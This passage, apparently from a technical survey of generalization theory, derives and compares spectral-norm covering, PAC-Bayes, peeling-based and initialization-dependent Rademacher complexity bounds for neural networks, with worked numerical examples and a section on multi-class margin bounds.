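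(b_i²/ε_i²)·‖X‖²·(∏_{j<i} ρ_j²s_j²)·ln(2W²).

The proof covers the outputs that each layer can produce on the data. Bartlett and colleagues contrast it with an older layer-by-layer proof, which covers the weight matrices themselves and so gives a bound that grows with the number of parameters.

### Dividing the error among the layers

We want a total error of ε and can choose how much of it each layer may cause. Write P for the product of all the ρ_j s_j. Replacing ε_i by e_i in the last formula collects the spectral norms of earlier and later layers into P, with only s_i missing, and the total log size becomes

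‖X‖²·P²·ln(2W²)·Σ_i (b_i/s_i)²/e_i².

It remains to minimise the sum subject to e_1 + ⋯ + e_L = ε. At the minimum, moving a little error from one layer to another must not help, so the derivatives −2(b_i/s_i)²/e_i³ must all be equal. This makes e_i proportional to (b_i/s_i)^{2/3}. If S = Σ_i (b_i/s_i)^{2/3}, then e_i = ε·(b_i/s_i)^{2/3}/S, and the sum equals S³/ε². So

ln N(ε) ≤ ‖X‖²·P²·S³·ln(2W²)/ε².

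This bound has the form C²/ε² with C = ‖X‖·P·S^{3/2}·√(ln(2W²)). The factor P·S^{3/2} is R_A with the limits s_i and b_i in place of the norms. The exponent 2/3 comes from dividing the error among the layers in the best way, and the exponent 3/2 comes from taking the square root of S³.

Suppose two layers have ratios b_i/s_i of 1 and 8. The best division of the error gives one fifth to the first layer and four fifths to the second, and the resulting factor is S³ = (1 + 4)³ = 125. Splitting the error equally would give 4·(1 + 64) = 260, which about doubles the log of the cover's size. In general, the equal split replaces S^{3/2} with L·(Σ_i (b_i/s_i)²)^{1/2}, which appears again in the comparison with PAC-Bayes bounds.

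### From the cover to the theorem

Passing this cover through the ramp loss and Dudley's integral, and then applying the basic margin theorem, gives a bound for fixed limits on the norms. This is Lemma A.8 of Bartlett and colleagues, whose complexity term is

72·‖X‖·ln(2W)·ln(n)/(γn) · P·S^{3/2}.

An extra 8/n is negligible. In Yang's derivation, stopping the integral at 1/√n gives 48·√(ln(2W²)), and rounding √(ln(2W²)) up to 1.5·ln(2W) gives the 72·ln(2W).

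We still have to remove the limits s_i and b_i, because we only know the norms after training. The grid argument for the margin level also works for the L spectral norms and the L (2,1) norms, with grid values 1/L, 2/L, 3/L, .... The bound then holds for every trained network with each norm rounded up to the next grid value, which adds at most 1/L. If the spectral norms are all 1, this increases their product by a factor of at most (1 + 1/L)^L, which is less than e at every depth. A grid that doubled each norm could increase the product by a factor of 2^L.

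Yang points out that the grid does not need to cover ‖X‖, as it does in Bartlett and colleagues' proof, because the Rademacher complexity on the sample may depend on the sample. Yang also found an error in their grid over γ. Its first cell contains the values of γ above n/2, but the proof dismisses it as the case γ < 2/n, where the bound exceeds 1 anyway. A grid over all powers of 2, large and small, fixes the error.

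### A worked example

Take a ReLU network with L = 3, W = 1,000 and n = 50,000 inputs of length 1, so ‖X‖ = √50,000 ≈ 223.6. Let every layer have spectral norm 1 and (2,1) norm 10, with M_i = 0. For instance, each matrix could have ten rows of length 1 at right angles to each other and zeros elsewhere. Then R_A = 10·3^{3/2} ≈ 52, and the complexity term in Lemma A.8 is

72 · 223.6 · 7.60 · 10.82 · 52 / (50,000·γ) ≈ 1,376/γ.

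The network cannot increase the length of its input, so an example's score vector has length at most 1 and no margin exceeds √2. At any margin level γ ≥ √2, every example therefore counts as a failure. For γ < √2, the complexity term is more than 970. In the full theorem, with its grid, the complexity term is about 5,100/γ, and the confidence term rises from 0.02 to 0.07 for δ = 0.01.

The table shows how much each ingredient contributes at γ = 1. The last two rows show the effect of removing one ingredient and are not theorems.

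| Complexity term | Value at n = 50,000 | Examples needed to bring it below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma A.8 | 1,376 | 5.9 × 10¹¹ |
| Yang's constant, before rounding | 460 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Best stopping point in Dudley's integral | vacuous | 6.5 × 10⁸ |
| Lemma A.8 with R_A replaced by the product of spectral norms | 26 | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
| ‖X‖·R_A/n, without constants and logarithms | 0.23 | 2,700 |

The value 1,376 is the product of 0.23 and a factor of 5,900 from constants and logarithms. Much of that factor is avoidable. The best stopping point in Dudley's integral reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 900, to 650 million, which is still 13,000 times the size of CIFAR-10. The sharper Lipschitz constant √2/γ for the ramp loss would halve the number again. Smaller weight norms would not be enough either. For three layers with spectral norms of 1 and M_i = 0, R_A is at least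 3^{3/2} ≈ 5.2, and even at that value the bound requires about 6.5 million examples.

In this example, the constants loosen the bound more than R_A does, whose correction factor is 52. But a (2,1) norm of 10 is very favourable. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of independent normal entries, scaled to spectral norm 1, has rows of length about ½, so its (2,1) norm is about 500. Three such layers give R_A ≈ 2,600 and raise the complexity term in Lemma A.8 to about 69,000/γ. Using the initial weights as reference matrices would leave only the part of R_A due to training. In their 2025 paper on rank-sparse networks, Ledent, Alves and Lei judge that bounds of this type explain some of the success of deep networks but are largely vacuous, by wide margins.

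### A lower bound

How much of R_A is unavoidable? Bartlett and colleagues give a partial answer in their Theorem 3.4. It concerns ReLU networks with a single output, at least two units in every hidden layer, and a product of spectral norms of at most s. For some constant c > 0, the Rademacher complexity of this class is at least

c·s·‖X‖/n.

Both the preprint and the published conference version omit the 1/n from the theorem, which cannot be right under the paper's definition of Rademacher complexity. With 50,000 inputs of length 1 and s = 1, the printed bound would be 224c, where c does not depend on n. The outputs of these networks lie between −1 and 1, so the complexity is at most 1. The proof computes the expected sum over the examples but does not divide it by n.

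The proof shows that the class contains every linear function x ↦ a·x with ‖a‖ ≤ s/2. Let the first layer have one unit with weights a and another with weights −a. After the ReLU, these units output max(0, a·x) and max(0, −a·x). The middle layers copy these two numbers, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first, which gives a·x. The spectral norms are √2·‖a‖ for the first layer, 1 for each middle layer and √2 for the last, so their product is 2‖a‖, which is at most s. The Rademacher complexity of these linear functions is s/(2n)·E‖Σ ε_i x_i‖, and the expectation is at least ‖X‖/√2 by the Khintchine–Kahane inequality. This gives c = 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.35.

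The product of the spectral norms cannot be replaced by the spectral norm of the product matrix A_L⋯A_1, which can be much smaller. Suppose the first layer maps a number x to (x, −x) and the second adds its two inputs. The product of these matrices is zero, but with a ReLU between them the network computes |x|.

The lower bound includes the product of spectral norms but not the correction. In the networks used in the proof, the ratio of (2,1) norm to spectral norm is at most 2 in every layer, so the upper bound exceeds the lower one by a factor of order L^{3/2}, up to constants and logarithms. However, spectral norms alone are not enough for a good upper bound. Golowich and colleagues prove that if they are the only restriction, the complexity after a 1/γ-Lipschitz loss can be of order √W·s/(γ√n) for inputs of length at most 1. They choose the data and the loss to suit their proof, and for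 more than one layer they need an activation that does not act on each coordinate separately. A good upper bound therefore needs another quantity to control the effect of width, and the (2,1) norms are one option.

A bound that depends on the weights only through norms can also be much looser than necessary. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives a spectral-norm bound from a finer bound by replacing each logarithm of the form ln(1 + x) with x, and shows that the finer bound can be exponentially smaller.

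### The PAC-Bayes bound

Shortly after the first version of the theorem appeared, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar result without covers. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to networks with random weights. One fixes a prior distribution over the weights before seeing the data, then adds random noise to the learned weights after training. With high probability, the average test error of the noisy networks exceeds their average training error by at most a term of order √(KL/n), up to logarithms, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the noisy weights is from the prior.

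The margin lets us relate the errors of the noisy network to those of the original. If the noise changes every score by less than γ/4, it changes the gap between any two scores by less than γ/2. So if the original network misclassifies an example, the noisy one has a margin below γ/2 on it, and if the noisy network has a margin below γ/2 on a training example, the original has a margin below γ. The argument only requires the noise to change every score by less than γ/4 with probability at least ½.

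How much noise can a network tolerate? Let U_i be the noise in layer i and B the length of the longest input. If each ‖U_i‖_σ is at most ‖A_i‖_σ/L, the scores change by at most

e·B·(∏_i ‖A_i‖_σ)·Σ_i ‖U_i‖_σ/‖A_i‖_σ.

The proof is an induction over the layers much like the one for covers, and the factor e comes from (1 + 1/L)^L. Neyshabur and colleagues use independent normal noise of standard deviation τ in every weight, for which ‖U_i‖_σ is of order τ√W up to a logarithm. With a normal prior of the same τ centred at zero, KL is Σ_i ‖A_i‖_F²/(2τ²). More noise means a smaller KL, so they take the largest τ that the margin allows, which is proportional to γ/(L√W). The outcome is a complexity term of order

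(B/(γ√n)) · √(ln(LW)) · (∏_i ‖A_i‖_σ) · L√W · (Σ_i ‖A_i‖_F²/‖A_i‖_σ²)^{1/2}.

This has the same product of spectral norms as R_A, but the correction uses Frobenius norms and contains the width explicitly.

When Neyshabur and colleagues first compared the two bounds, neither was always better. The first version of the covering bound used the sum of the absolute values of all the weights where the current one has the (2,1) norm. That sum is large for dense matrices, which favoured the PAC-Bayes bound, while extremely sparse matrices favoured the covering bound. Bartlett and colleagues then moved to the (2,1) norm and showed that their bound is at least as good, apart from logarithms. Their argument takes two steps:

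- A sum of at most W row lengths is at most √W times the square root of the sum of their squares, so ‖A_iᵀ‖_{2,1} ≤ √W·‖A_i‖_F.
- For any non-negative numbers r_1, …, r_L, (Σ r_i^{2/3})^{3/2} ≤ L·(Σ r_i²)^{1/2}. This is the inequality between the best division of the error and the equal one.

Together they imply that R_A is at most the corresponding factor in the PAC-Bayes bound, and the same steps work for A_i − M_i. The data term is also no larger, since ‖X‖/n ≤ B/√n. Neyshabur and colleagues agree in their revised paper that the new bound is always better than theirs. The two bounds match when all units have weight vectors of the same length and all layers have the same ratio.

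The comparison leaves out constants and logarithms, and including them can change which bound is smaller. In the worked example, each layer has ten orthonormal rows, so its Frobenius norm is √10 and the PAC-Bayes factor is 3·√1,000·√30 ≈ 520, ten times R_A. But with the constants from its proof, the PAC-Bayes complexity term is about 850/γ, smaller than the 1,376/γ from Lemma A.8 though larger than the 460/γ from Yang's constant, and all three bounds are vacuous.

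Neyshabur and colleagues also compared their bound with the VC bound, which depends on the number of weights. Even if B·∏‖A_i‖_σ/γ is as small as a useful margin permits, their bound improves on the VC bound only if ‖A_i‖_F is well below √(W/L)·‖A_i‖_σ. A matrix of unstructured random weights does not meet this condition, which requires some structure, such as low rank, many similar units, or many rows close to zero.

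## Bounding Rademacher complexity layer by layer, without covers

The proof of the spectral-norm theorem bounds the Rademacher complexity through covers, which introduce large constants and logarithms. For linear functions, the Rademacher complexity can be bounded directly, without covers. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether their theorem can also be proved this way. The oldest direct method for deep networks is peeling, which removes one layer at a time inside the expectation until only the data remain.

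Take two classes and a ReLU network with a single output,

g(x) = A_L φ(A_{L−1} ⋯ φ(A_1 x) ⋯ ),

so that A_L is a single row. Limit the Frobenius norm of every layer by ‖A_i‖_F ≤ m_i, and write P_F for the product m_1⋯m_L.

### Peeling off a layer

Let h(x) be the vector that enters layer L − 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ ε_i g(x_i) is at most m_L times the length of Σ ε_i φ(A_{L−1} h(x_i)). The next step removes A_{L−1} and the activation φ.

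**Lemma.** If A ranges over the matrices with ‖A‖_F ≤ m and h over any class of vector-valued functions, then

E sup_{h, A} ‖Σ ε_i φ(A h(x_i))‖ ≤ 2m · E sup_h ‖Σ ε_i h(x_i)‖.

It is enough to consider matrices A with a single nonzero row. Let a_j be the rows of A. Since the ReLU satisfies φ(cz) = cφ(z) for c ≥ 0, unit j contributes ‖a_j‖ times what it would contribute with a weight vector of length 1. The squared length on the left is therefore Σ_j ‖a_j‖²u_j², where u_j is the signed sum for the rescaled unit. The ‖a_j‖² add up to at most m², so the total is at most m² times the largest u_j². A matrix reaches this bound if its only nonzero row is the a_j with the largest u_j², rescaled to length m.

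*Removing the absolute value.* We still have to bound the supremum of |Σ ε_i φ(a·h(x_i))| over vectors a of length at most m. The contraction inequality does not cover absolute values, so we split |z| into max(z, 0) + max(−z, 0). Setting a = 0 makes the sum zero, so the supremum of the sum without the absolute value is never negative and therefore bounds the first part. The second part's supremum has the same expectation as the first's because −ε_i has the same distribution as ε_i, so this step introduces the factor 2.

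*Contraction.* The ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, so we can now drop it for free, and Cauchy–Schwarz takes out a.

Applying the lemma to all L − 1 activations leaves E‖Σ ε_i x_i‖, which is at most ‖X‖, and so

Rad_S ≤ 2^{L−1}·P_F·‖X‖/n.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved a bound of this type in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015), with the factor 2^{L−1}. The width does not appear in the bound, but each additional layer doubles it, even if that layer's weight matrix has Frobenius norm 1. At 30 layers the factor is about 540 million.

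Golowich and colleagues point out that contraction with absolute values needs the factor of 2 in general, but they give an example that suggests it should not accumulate with depth. The example is the class of ReLU networks with one unit per layer, whose weights have a product of at most M in absolute value. Whatever their depth, these networks compute exactly the functions φ(w·x) with ‖w‖ ≤ M, so their complexity is at most M‖X‖/n. A good bound should therefore have no depth factor for this class.

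### Peeling inside an exponential

Their remedy is to collect the factors of 2 inside a logarithm. For any random variable Z and any λ > 0, E Z ≤ (1/λ)·ln E exp(λZ), which is also how the proof of Massart's lemma begins. Let Z be the supremum of Σ ε_i g(x_i). The peeling lemma still works inside the exponential:

E sup exp(λ‖Σ ε_i φ(A h(x_i))‖) ≤ 2 · E sup exp(λm‖Σ ε_i h(x_i)‖).

The proof is the same, except that the second step uses exp(λ|z|) ≤ exp(λz) + exp(−λz). The norm limit m moves into the exponent, while the 2 stays in front. After all the layers, rounding the number of factors up to L, we have

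n·Rad_S ≤ (1/λ)·ln(2^L · E exp(λP_F‖Σ ε_i x_i‖)).

The 2^L now contributes only L·ln 2/λ. The random length P_F‖Σ ε_i x_i‖ has mean at most P_F‖X‖, and flipping the sign ε_i changes it by at most 2P_F‖x_i‖. The bounded-differences argument behind McDiarmid's inequality then shows that its fluctuations add at most λP_F²‖X‖²/2. Altogether,

n·Rad_S ≤ L·ln 2/λ + λP_F²‖X‖²/2 + P_F‖X‖.

A large λ makes the depth cheap and the fluctuations expensive. The best choice is λ = √(2L·ln 2)/(P_F‖X‖).

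**Theorem (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir).** Rad_S ≤ (√(2L·ln 2) + 1)·P_F·‖X‖/n.

At 30 layers the depth factor falls from 540 million to 7.4. A function that grows faster than the exponential might reduce it further, but the last expectation, which involves ‖Σ ε_i x_i‖, would then be hard to bound.

The technique also works under Bartlett's original 1996 restriction, that the absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to at most a. If all input coordinates lie between −1 and 1, the complexity is at most 2a^L·√(L + 1 + ln d)/√n. This bound holds for every coordinatewise activation φ with Lipschitz constant 1 and φ(0) = 0, because its proof never rescales a unit.

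For Frobenius norms, Golowich and colleagues also prove a lower bound. With inputs of length at most 1, they choose data and a 1/γ-Lipschitz loss for which the Rademacher complexity, after applying the loss, is at least of order P_F/(γ√n). The dependence on P_F therefore can't be improved for this class, and only the factor √L might be unnecessary.

### Trading depth for sample size

A second theorem in the same paper removes the depth from the bound. Suppose that P_F is not much larger than Γ, a lower limit on the product of the spectral norms. The product of the ratios ‖A_i‖_F/‖A_i‖_σ is then at most P_F/Γ, and each ratio is at least 1 because a matrix's Frobenius norm is at least its spectral norm. So at least one of the first r layers has a ratio of at most (P_F/Γ)^{1/r}. For example, if P_F/Γ = 100 and r = 100, some layer has a ratio of at most 1.047. Its second singular value is at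 most 31% of its largest, so the matrix is close to a rank-1 matrix.

Replacing that layer by its best approximation of rank 1 changes the network's output by at most a multiple of √(ln(P_F/Γ)/r), relative to the largest output the norms permit. A layer of rank 1 passes on a single number. The new network is therefore a network of depth at most r followed by a Lipschitz function of one variable, and allowing all such functions multiplies the complexity by only a power of ln n. (The proof of this last fact does use covers and Dudley's integral.) The shallow part costs √(r/n) and the replacement costs √(ln(P_F/Γ)/r). Balancing them gives a bound of order

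(P_F/(γ·n^{1/4}))·√(ln(P_F/Γ)), up to powers of ln n,

for inputs of length at most 1, with the logarithm of P_F/Γ replaced by 1 if it is smaller.

The rate has slowed to n^{−1/4}. If we ignore constants but keep the powers of ln n, this version beats the √L version only when L exceeds √n·(ln n)^{3/2}, which is about 8,000 layers for 50,000 examples. The same conversion removes the L^{3/2} from the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, but slows the rate to n^{−1/8} when Frobenius norms control the layers. The conversion is mainly useful for showing that a bound independent of depth and width exists.

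Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, gets rid of most of the depth dependence without giving up the rate n^{−1/2}. Let R(d) be the product of the spectral-norm limits of the first d layers divided by the product of their Frobenius-norm limits, with R(0) = 1. For inputs of length at most 1, Sellke's bound is

Rad_S ≤ (15·P_F/√n)·√(R(0) + R(1) + ⋯ + R(L−1)).

Golowich and colleagues peel all the layers before they control the fluctuations, so the fluctuations have the scale P_F. Sellke peels the layers in blocks and controls the fluctuations at each block boundary. There, the product of the spectral norms of the remaining depth-d network bounds its output, so flipping a sign changes much less. The relative size of the fluctuations is R(d), which allows a larger λ for the layers above. A block of b layers starting at depth d contributes R(d)·√b, and Sellke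 chooses the blocks so that R roughly halves from one to the next.

If every layer has four equal singular values, each ratio of spectral to Frobenius norm is ½, the sum is less than 2, and the factor after P_F/√n is at most 21 at any depth. If all layers have rank 1, every R(d) is 1 and the √L returns, although the networks with one unit per layer show that it is unnecessary there. Sellke's constant is large enough that, with four equal singular values, the simpler factor √(2L·ln 2) + 1 stays below this bound of 21 until almost 300 layers, when P_F is already about 2^300 times the product of the spectral norms.

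### Frobenius products against spectral products

The comparison with the covering bound depends on that last ratio. A layer with r singular values equal to 1 has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm √r. For L such layers P_F is r^{L/2}, and since the bound shrinks as 1/√n, the sample size must be of order r^L to make it small, as *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* points out. With r = 10 and L = 10, that is ten billion examples. In R_A the product of the spectral norms is 1. The (2,1) norm of each transposed matrix lies between r and √(rW), so R_A is at most L^{3/2}·√(rW), and the sample size required by the covering bound is at most of order L³rW, up to logarithms.

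For shallow networks the order can reverse. The table gives the complexity term, 2·Rad_S(F_γ), for 50,000 inputs of length 1 and networks of width 1,000 with a single output. Each layer except the last has ten orthonormal rows, and its other rows are zero. The last layer is a row of length 1. The margin is γ = 1, the largest these networks can reach. The covering column uses half the constant of Lemma A.8 because there is only one output.

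| Depth L | Peeling (√L version) | Covering (Lemma A.8, halved) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 437 |
| 6 | 11 | 1,577 |
| 11 | 4,387 | 4,323 |
| 20 | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 11,152 |

At three layers peeling gives a useful number where the covering bound is hopeless. The two cross at eleven layers, where both are vacuous.

When inputs have length 1, no output exceeds the product of the spectral norms, so no useful margin γ does either. The peeling bound contains the factor P_F/γ, so it is at least 2(√(2L·ln 2) + 1)/√n times the product of the ratios ‖A_i‖_F/‖A_i‖_σ. For ten layers and 50,000 examples, this lower bound is below 1 only if the product of the ratios is below about 24. The geometric mean of ‖A_i‖_F²/‖A_i‖_σ² across the nine hidden layers must therefore be about 2 or less, so typical layers have to be close to rank 1 or 2.

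Peeling with spectral norms instead of Frobenius norms does not fix this. A bound on the spectral norm allows all W rows of a matrix to have the maximum length at once, so the single-row argument fails and each layer can contribute a factor of √W. Peeling multiplies the norms that control each layer's complexity, whereas the covering proof multiplies only the spectral norms and adds one correction per layer. A direct proof of the theorem would also have to add these corrections instead of multiplying them.

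### A chain rule for Gaussian complexity

Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024), in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, achieve the addition for layers of low rank. They use Gaussian complexity, which replaces the random signs by independent standard normal variables, and give every output coordinate of a layer its own variables. They do this because limiting the rank does not improve a bound based on the length ‖Σ ε_i h(x_i)‖ that appears in peeling. For any given vector, some matrix of rank 1 already stretches it by the factor s, the most that a matrix of spectral norm at most s can.

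Their main tool is a chain rule due to Andreas Maurer. Let Y be the set of outputs that the lower layers can produce on the sample, and F the class of functions the next layer can compute. Writing G for the Gaussian complexity without the factor 1/n, the rule is

G(F(Y)) ≤ C_1·Lip(F)·G(Y) + C_2·D(Y)·R(F, Y) + G(F(y_0)),

where Lip(F) is the Lipschitz constant of the next layer, D(Y) is the diameter of Y, R(F, Y) measures how flexibly the next layer can separate two points relative to their distance, y_0 is any point of Y, and C_1 and C_2 are universal constants. The complexity of the lower layers passes upwards multiplied by a spectral norm, and the next layer's own complexity joins as a separate term. For layers of rank at most r and inputs of bounded length, the outcome is of order

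(∏_i ‖A_i‖_σ)·C_1^L·L·r·√(W/n).

The ranks and widths do not multiply across layers, but the constant C_1 does. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* praises the short proof and its few logarithmic factors but criticises this constant, which it puts at 11 or more because C_1 collects the constants of generic chaining, a refinement of Dudley's method. Over ten layers, a factor of 11 per layer multiplies to 26 billion. At large depths, the bound improves on the r^{L/2} of peeling only if √r exceeds C_1, which for C_1 = 11 means a rank above 121. It is also worse than the covering theorem, whose factor for the same layers is at most L^{3/2}·√(rW) times logarithms. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) derives a more explicit version in which each layer contributes a term of order √(rW), but a constant still multiplies the norm of each layer after the first. The chain rule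 therefore has the additive structure of the covering proof but does not yet give the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, in which only the spectral norms can contribute a factor exponential in L.

### Distance from the initial weights

The bound in the covering theorem also depends on each layer's distance from a reference matrix M_i. Peeling does not allow this, because its single-row step relies on rescaling units, which does not work with a constraint centred on M_i.

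The centre has no influence on the Rademacher complexity of a single linear output, but with vector outputs the difficulty it causes is partly real, not just technical. Magen and Shamir (2023) show this in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*. They study functions x ↦ ψ(Ax), where ψ is a fixed 1-Lipschitz function of the whole vector Ax, ‖x‖ ≤ 1 and ‖A − M‖_F ≤ b. For M = 0, the number of examples needed for accuracy ε does not depend on the dimensions of A, but it is exponential in b²/ε². For M ≠ 0, no finite number works for all dimensions, even when b = 1 and ‖M‖_σ is only 2√2·ε.

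Their construction for M ≠ 0 starts, for any n, with inputs x_1, …, x_n and a matrix M such that Mx_i identifies the index i. For each of the 2ⁿ labellings, changing part of a single column of M gives a matrix A such that Ax_i also contains a code for the entire labelling. The function ψ maps the index and the code to the i-th label. The change has Frobenius norm at most 1 because the unit ball in n dimensions has room for 2ⁿ codes at least ½ apart. The class can therefore produce every labelling of n points with margin ε, for any ε up to ¼. This does not contradict the covering theorem. A typical column of n entries and length 1 spreads over n rows, so its (2,1) norm, the sum of its row lengths, is of order √n, which makes the covering bound vacuous here.

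Golowich and colleagues remark that their argument extends easily to several outputs followed by a Lipschitz loss. Magen and Shamir's exponential lower bound for M = 0 means that this cannot hold for every Lipschitz loss without some dependence on the number of outputs. In their example, the number of outputs is itself exponential in b²/ε². Magen and Shamir also find a convex ψ with the same property as in the case M ≠ 0. For convex losses, stochastic gradient descent learns from about b²/ε² examples, so learning can succeed in a class where uniform convergence fails.

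Ordinary activations act on each coordinate separately, and this restores polynomial bounds. For two-layer networks with a smooth activation, which excludes the ReLU, Magen and Shamir prove a bound that depends on ‖A_1 − M_1‖_F, ‖M_1‖_σ and the length of the output weights, but not on width or input dimension. For deeper networks, their bound contains a power of ln n that increases with depth, and it covers only M_i = 0. They leave open the case of nonzero M_i.

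### A bound below 1 for two-layer networks

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, remove the smoothness condition for two layers. Hidden unit j has incoming weights a_j, which start at a_j⁰, and outgoing weights v_{1j}, …, v_{kj} to the k outputs. Their measure of complexity is a path norm,

κ = Σ_j (|v_{1j}| + ⋯ + |v_{kj}|)·‖a_j − a_j⁰‖.

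Each unit contributes to κ in proportion to how far training moved it and how strongly it affects the scores. By Cauchy–Schwarz, κ is at most √k·‖A_1 − M_1‖_F·‖A_2‖_F, where M_1 holds the initial weights, and it can be much smaller. For example, with one output, W outgoing weights all equal to 1/√W and only one unit moved, κ is √W times smaller than this bound.

For a loss with Lipschitz constant ρ in the Euclidean norm and values between 0 and 1, the gap between expected and average loss is at most of order

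ρκ‖X‖/n + (ρ‖A_2‖_F/n)·√(k·Σ_{i,j} φ(a_j⁰·x_i)²) + √(ln(1/δ)/n),

up to logarithms, for every Lipschitz activation and all trained weights at once. The middle term comes from the initial hidden layer, and Lei and Xie find that it does not grow with the width under the standard initialisation they use. By comparison, the covering theorem contains the (2,1) distance from initialisation, which can exceed the Frobenius distance by a factor of √W.

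The proof writes each unit's output as its initial output plus a change. The initial outputs are fixed features, so the calculation for linear functions applies to them. For the changes, Lei and Xie separate units that moved less than a small distance from the rest. The first group contributes little, by Cauchy–Schwarz and a variance bound. For the second group, they divide each unit's change by the distance it moved, which factors out κ and leaves the largest normalised change over all units. They then peel over the possible distances, whereas earlier proofs peeled layers. They sort the distances into ranges that double in size, bound the Rademacher complexity within each range by 2‖X‖/n for the ReLU, and combine the ranges and units, which introduces the square root of a logarithm.

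They also prove a lower bound for ReLU networks with one output. If the hidden layer can move by a total Frobenius distance b, and the output weights have length at most v, the complexity is at least

(b − r_0)·v·‖X‖/(4√2·n),

plus a term that matches the contribution of the initial hidden layer. Here r_0 is the length of the shortest initial weight vector, and the result requires b ≥ r_0. The largest possible κ in this class is b·v, so when b is well above r_0 the upper and lower bounds agree up to a logarithmic factor. The logarithm multiplies the spectral norm of X and not its Frobenius norm, so it matters less when the inputs point in many directions.

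Lei and Xie then computed the bound with all its constants for ReLU networks trained to distinguish the handwritten digits 1 and 7 in MNIST, with 13,007 training images, and airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, with 10,000. They scaled the inputs to length 1, used the ramp loss with γ = 1, and repeated every run with five random seeds. The hidden layer had from 2⁶ to 2¹⁸ units on MNIST and up to 2¹⁷ on CIFAR-10. Their bound stayed below 1 in every setting and hardly changed with width. None of the other bounds they evaluated, including the covering, PAC-Bayes, Frobenius-product and VC bounds, did so throughout. The widest MNIST network has 268 million weights in its first layer, more than 20,000 per training image.

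This is a real advance over the 1,376/γ of the earlier worked example, but the setting is much easier. The networks have two layers and the tasks have two classes, and one task is to separate a pair of digits that are easy to tell apart. Training stopped once the training error fell below 10%, or after 20 epochs on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, which favours weights that stay near their starting point. The quantity below 1 bounds only the gap, so a bound on the test error must also include the average ramp loss on the training set. On the MNIST task, always answering 1 is wrong for only 48% of the training images, so a bound on the test error has to fall below about one half before it shows that the network has learned anything.

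## How the bound depends on the number of classes

If no score changes by more than η, the margin changes by at most 2η, however many classes there are. Yet the first margin bounds for k classes grew like k² or k, which makes them useless for tasks with thousands of classes. Later proofs reduced the factor to √k and then to a power of ln k. Most of this work concerns linear classifiers f(x) = Ax, where row a_j of A produces the score of class j. This work also matters for deep networks, because their last layer is a linear classifier applied to the outputs of the layer below. To keep the formulas short, we assume that every input has length at most 1.

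### From k² to k

Let F_j be the class of functions that can produce the j-th score. The early proofs use the inequality introduced above, which bounds the complexity of a maximum of k scores by Rad_S(F_1) + ⋯ + Rad_S(F_k). Lei, Dogan and colleagues (2017), in *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification*, credit this inequality to Koltchinskii and Panchenko.

The margin is harder to bound than a plain maximum, because the label determines which k − 1 scores are compared with the correct class's score. We can handle this by splitting the sum by label. For a fixed class y, let s_i be +1 if y_i = y and −1 otherwise. The examples with label y contribute Σ ½(1 + s_i)·ε_i·M(f(x_i), y) to the sum. The products s_i ε_i have the same distribution as the ε_i, so the complexity of this contribution is at most that of x ↦ M(f(x), y) on the whole sample. By the inequality above,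 that is at most a sum of k complexities. Summing over the k labels gives k² terms.

A small change to the margin removes one factor of k. The ramp loss is 0 for every margin of γ or more, so replacing M by min(M, γ) does not affect it, and

min(M(v, y), γ) = v_y − max_j (v_j − γ·1[j = y]).

The maximum now runs over all k classes for every example. The label only subtracts a fixed number from one of the scores, and fixed numbers do not affect the complexity. The maximum therefore contributes one sum of k complexities, and the sign argument shows that v_y contributes at most another:

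Rad_S(F_γ) ≤ (2/γ)·(Rad_S(F_1) + ⋯ + Rad_S(F_k)).

With the factor 2 from symmetrisation, this is the factor 4k/γ met earlier in the lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science.

Lei and colleagues trace the quadratic bound to Koltchinskii and Panchenko and the linear one to *Multi-Class Deep Boosting* (Kuznetsov, Mohri and Syed, 2014), a paper on ensembles of decision trees. Accounts of this history are sometimes inconsistent. *Multi-class SVMs* (Lei, Dogan and colleagues, 2015) quotes one earlier bound with a factor of k but then lists the same work among the quadratic results. It attributes the linear bound to the modified margin.

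### What the sum over classes ignores

The sum treats the k score functions as if each could be chosen independently. In practice, a single constraint or penalty usually limits all the rows of A together. For example, the multi-class support vector machine of Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer minimises the average of max(0, 1 − M) plus a penalty on ‖A‖_F². If ‖A‖_F ≤ B, one row can have length B only if all the others are zero. The sum over classes allows every row to have length B at once, which gives a Frobenius norm of √k·B.

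Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, gives a contraction inequality that keeps the budget intact.

**Lemma (Maurer).** Let h_1, …, h_n be functions of k scores with Lipschitz constant ρ in the Euclidean norm. Then

E sup_f Σ_i ε_i h_i(f(x_i)) ≤ √2·ρ·E sup_f Σ_i Σ_j ε_ij f_j(x_i),

where the ε_ij are nk independent random signs.

The proof follows that of the scalar contraction inequality, one example at a time, and differs in a single step. The difference h_1(f(x_1)) − h_1(f′(x_1)) is at most ρ‖f(x_1) − f′(x_1)‖. In the scalar proof this was an absolute value. Here it is a length, and Khintchine's inequality turns a length into an average over random signs:

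‖v‖ ≤ √2·E|Σ_j ε_j v_j|.

Moving this average outside the supremum can only increase the result. The rest of the scalar argument then applies, with the k signs ε_11, …, ε_1k in place of ε_1.

The right-hand side is easy to compute for a linear classifier. Let z_j = Σ_i ε_ij x_i, a random vector whose expected squared length is ‖X‖². The double sum is then Σ_j a_j·z_j, and its largest value depends on the limit on A:

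- If every row has length at most a, the largest value is a·Σ_j ‖z_j‖, with expectation at most k·a·‖X‖.
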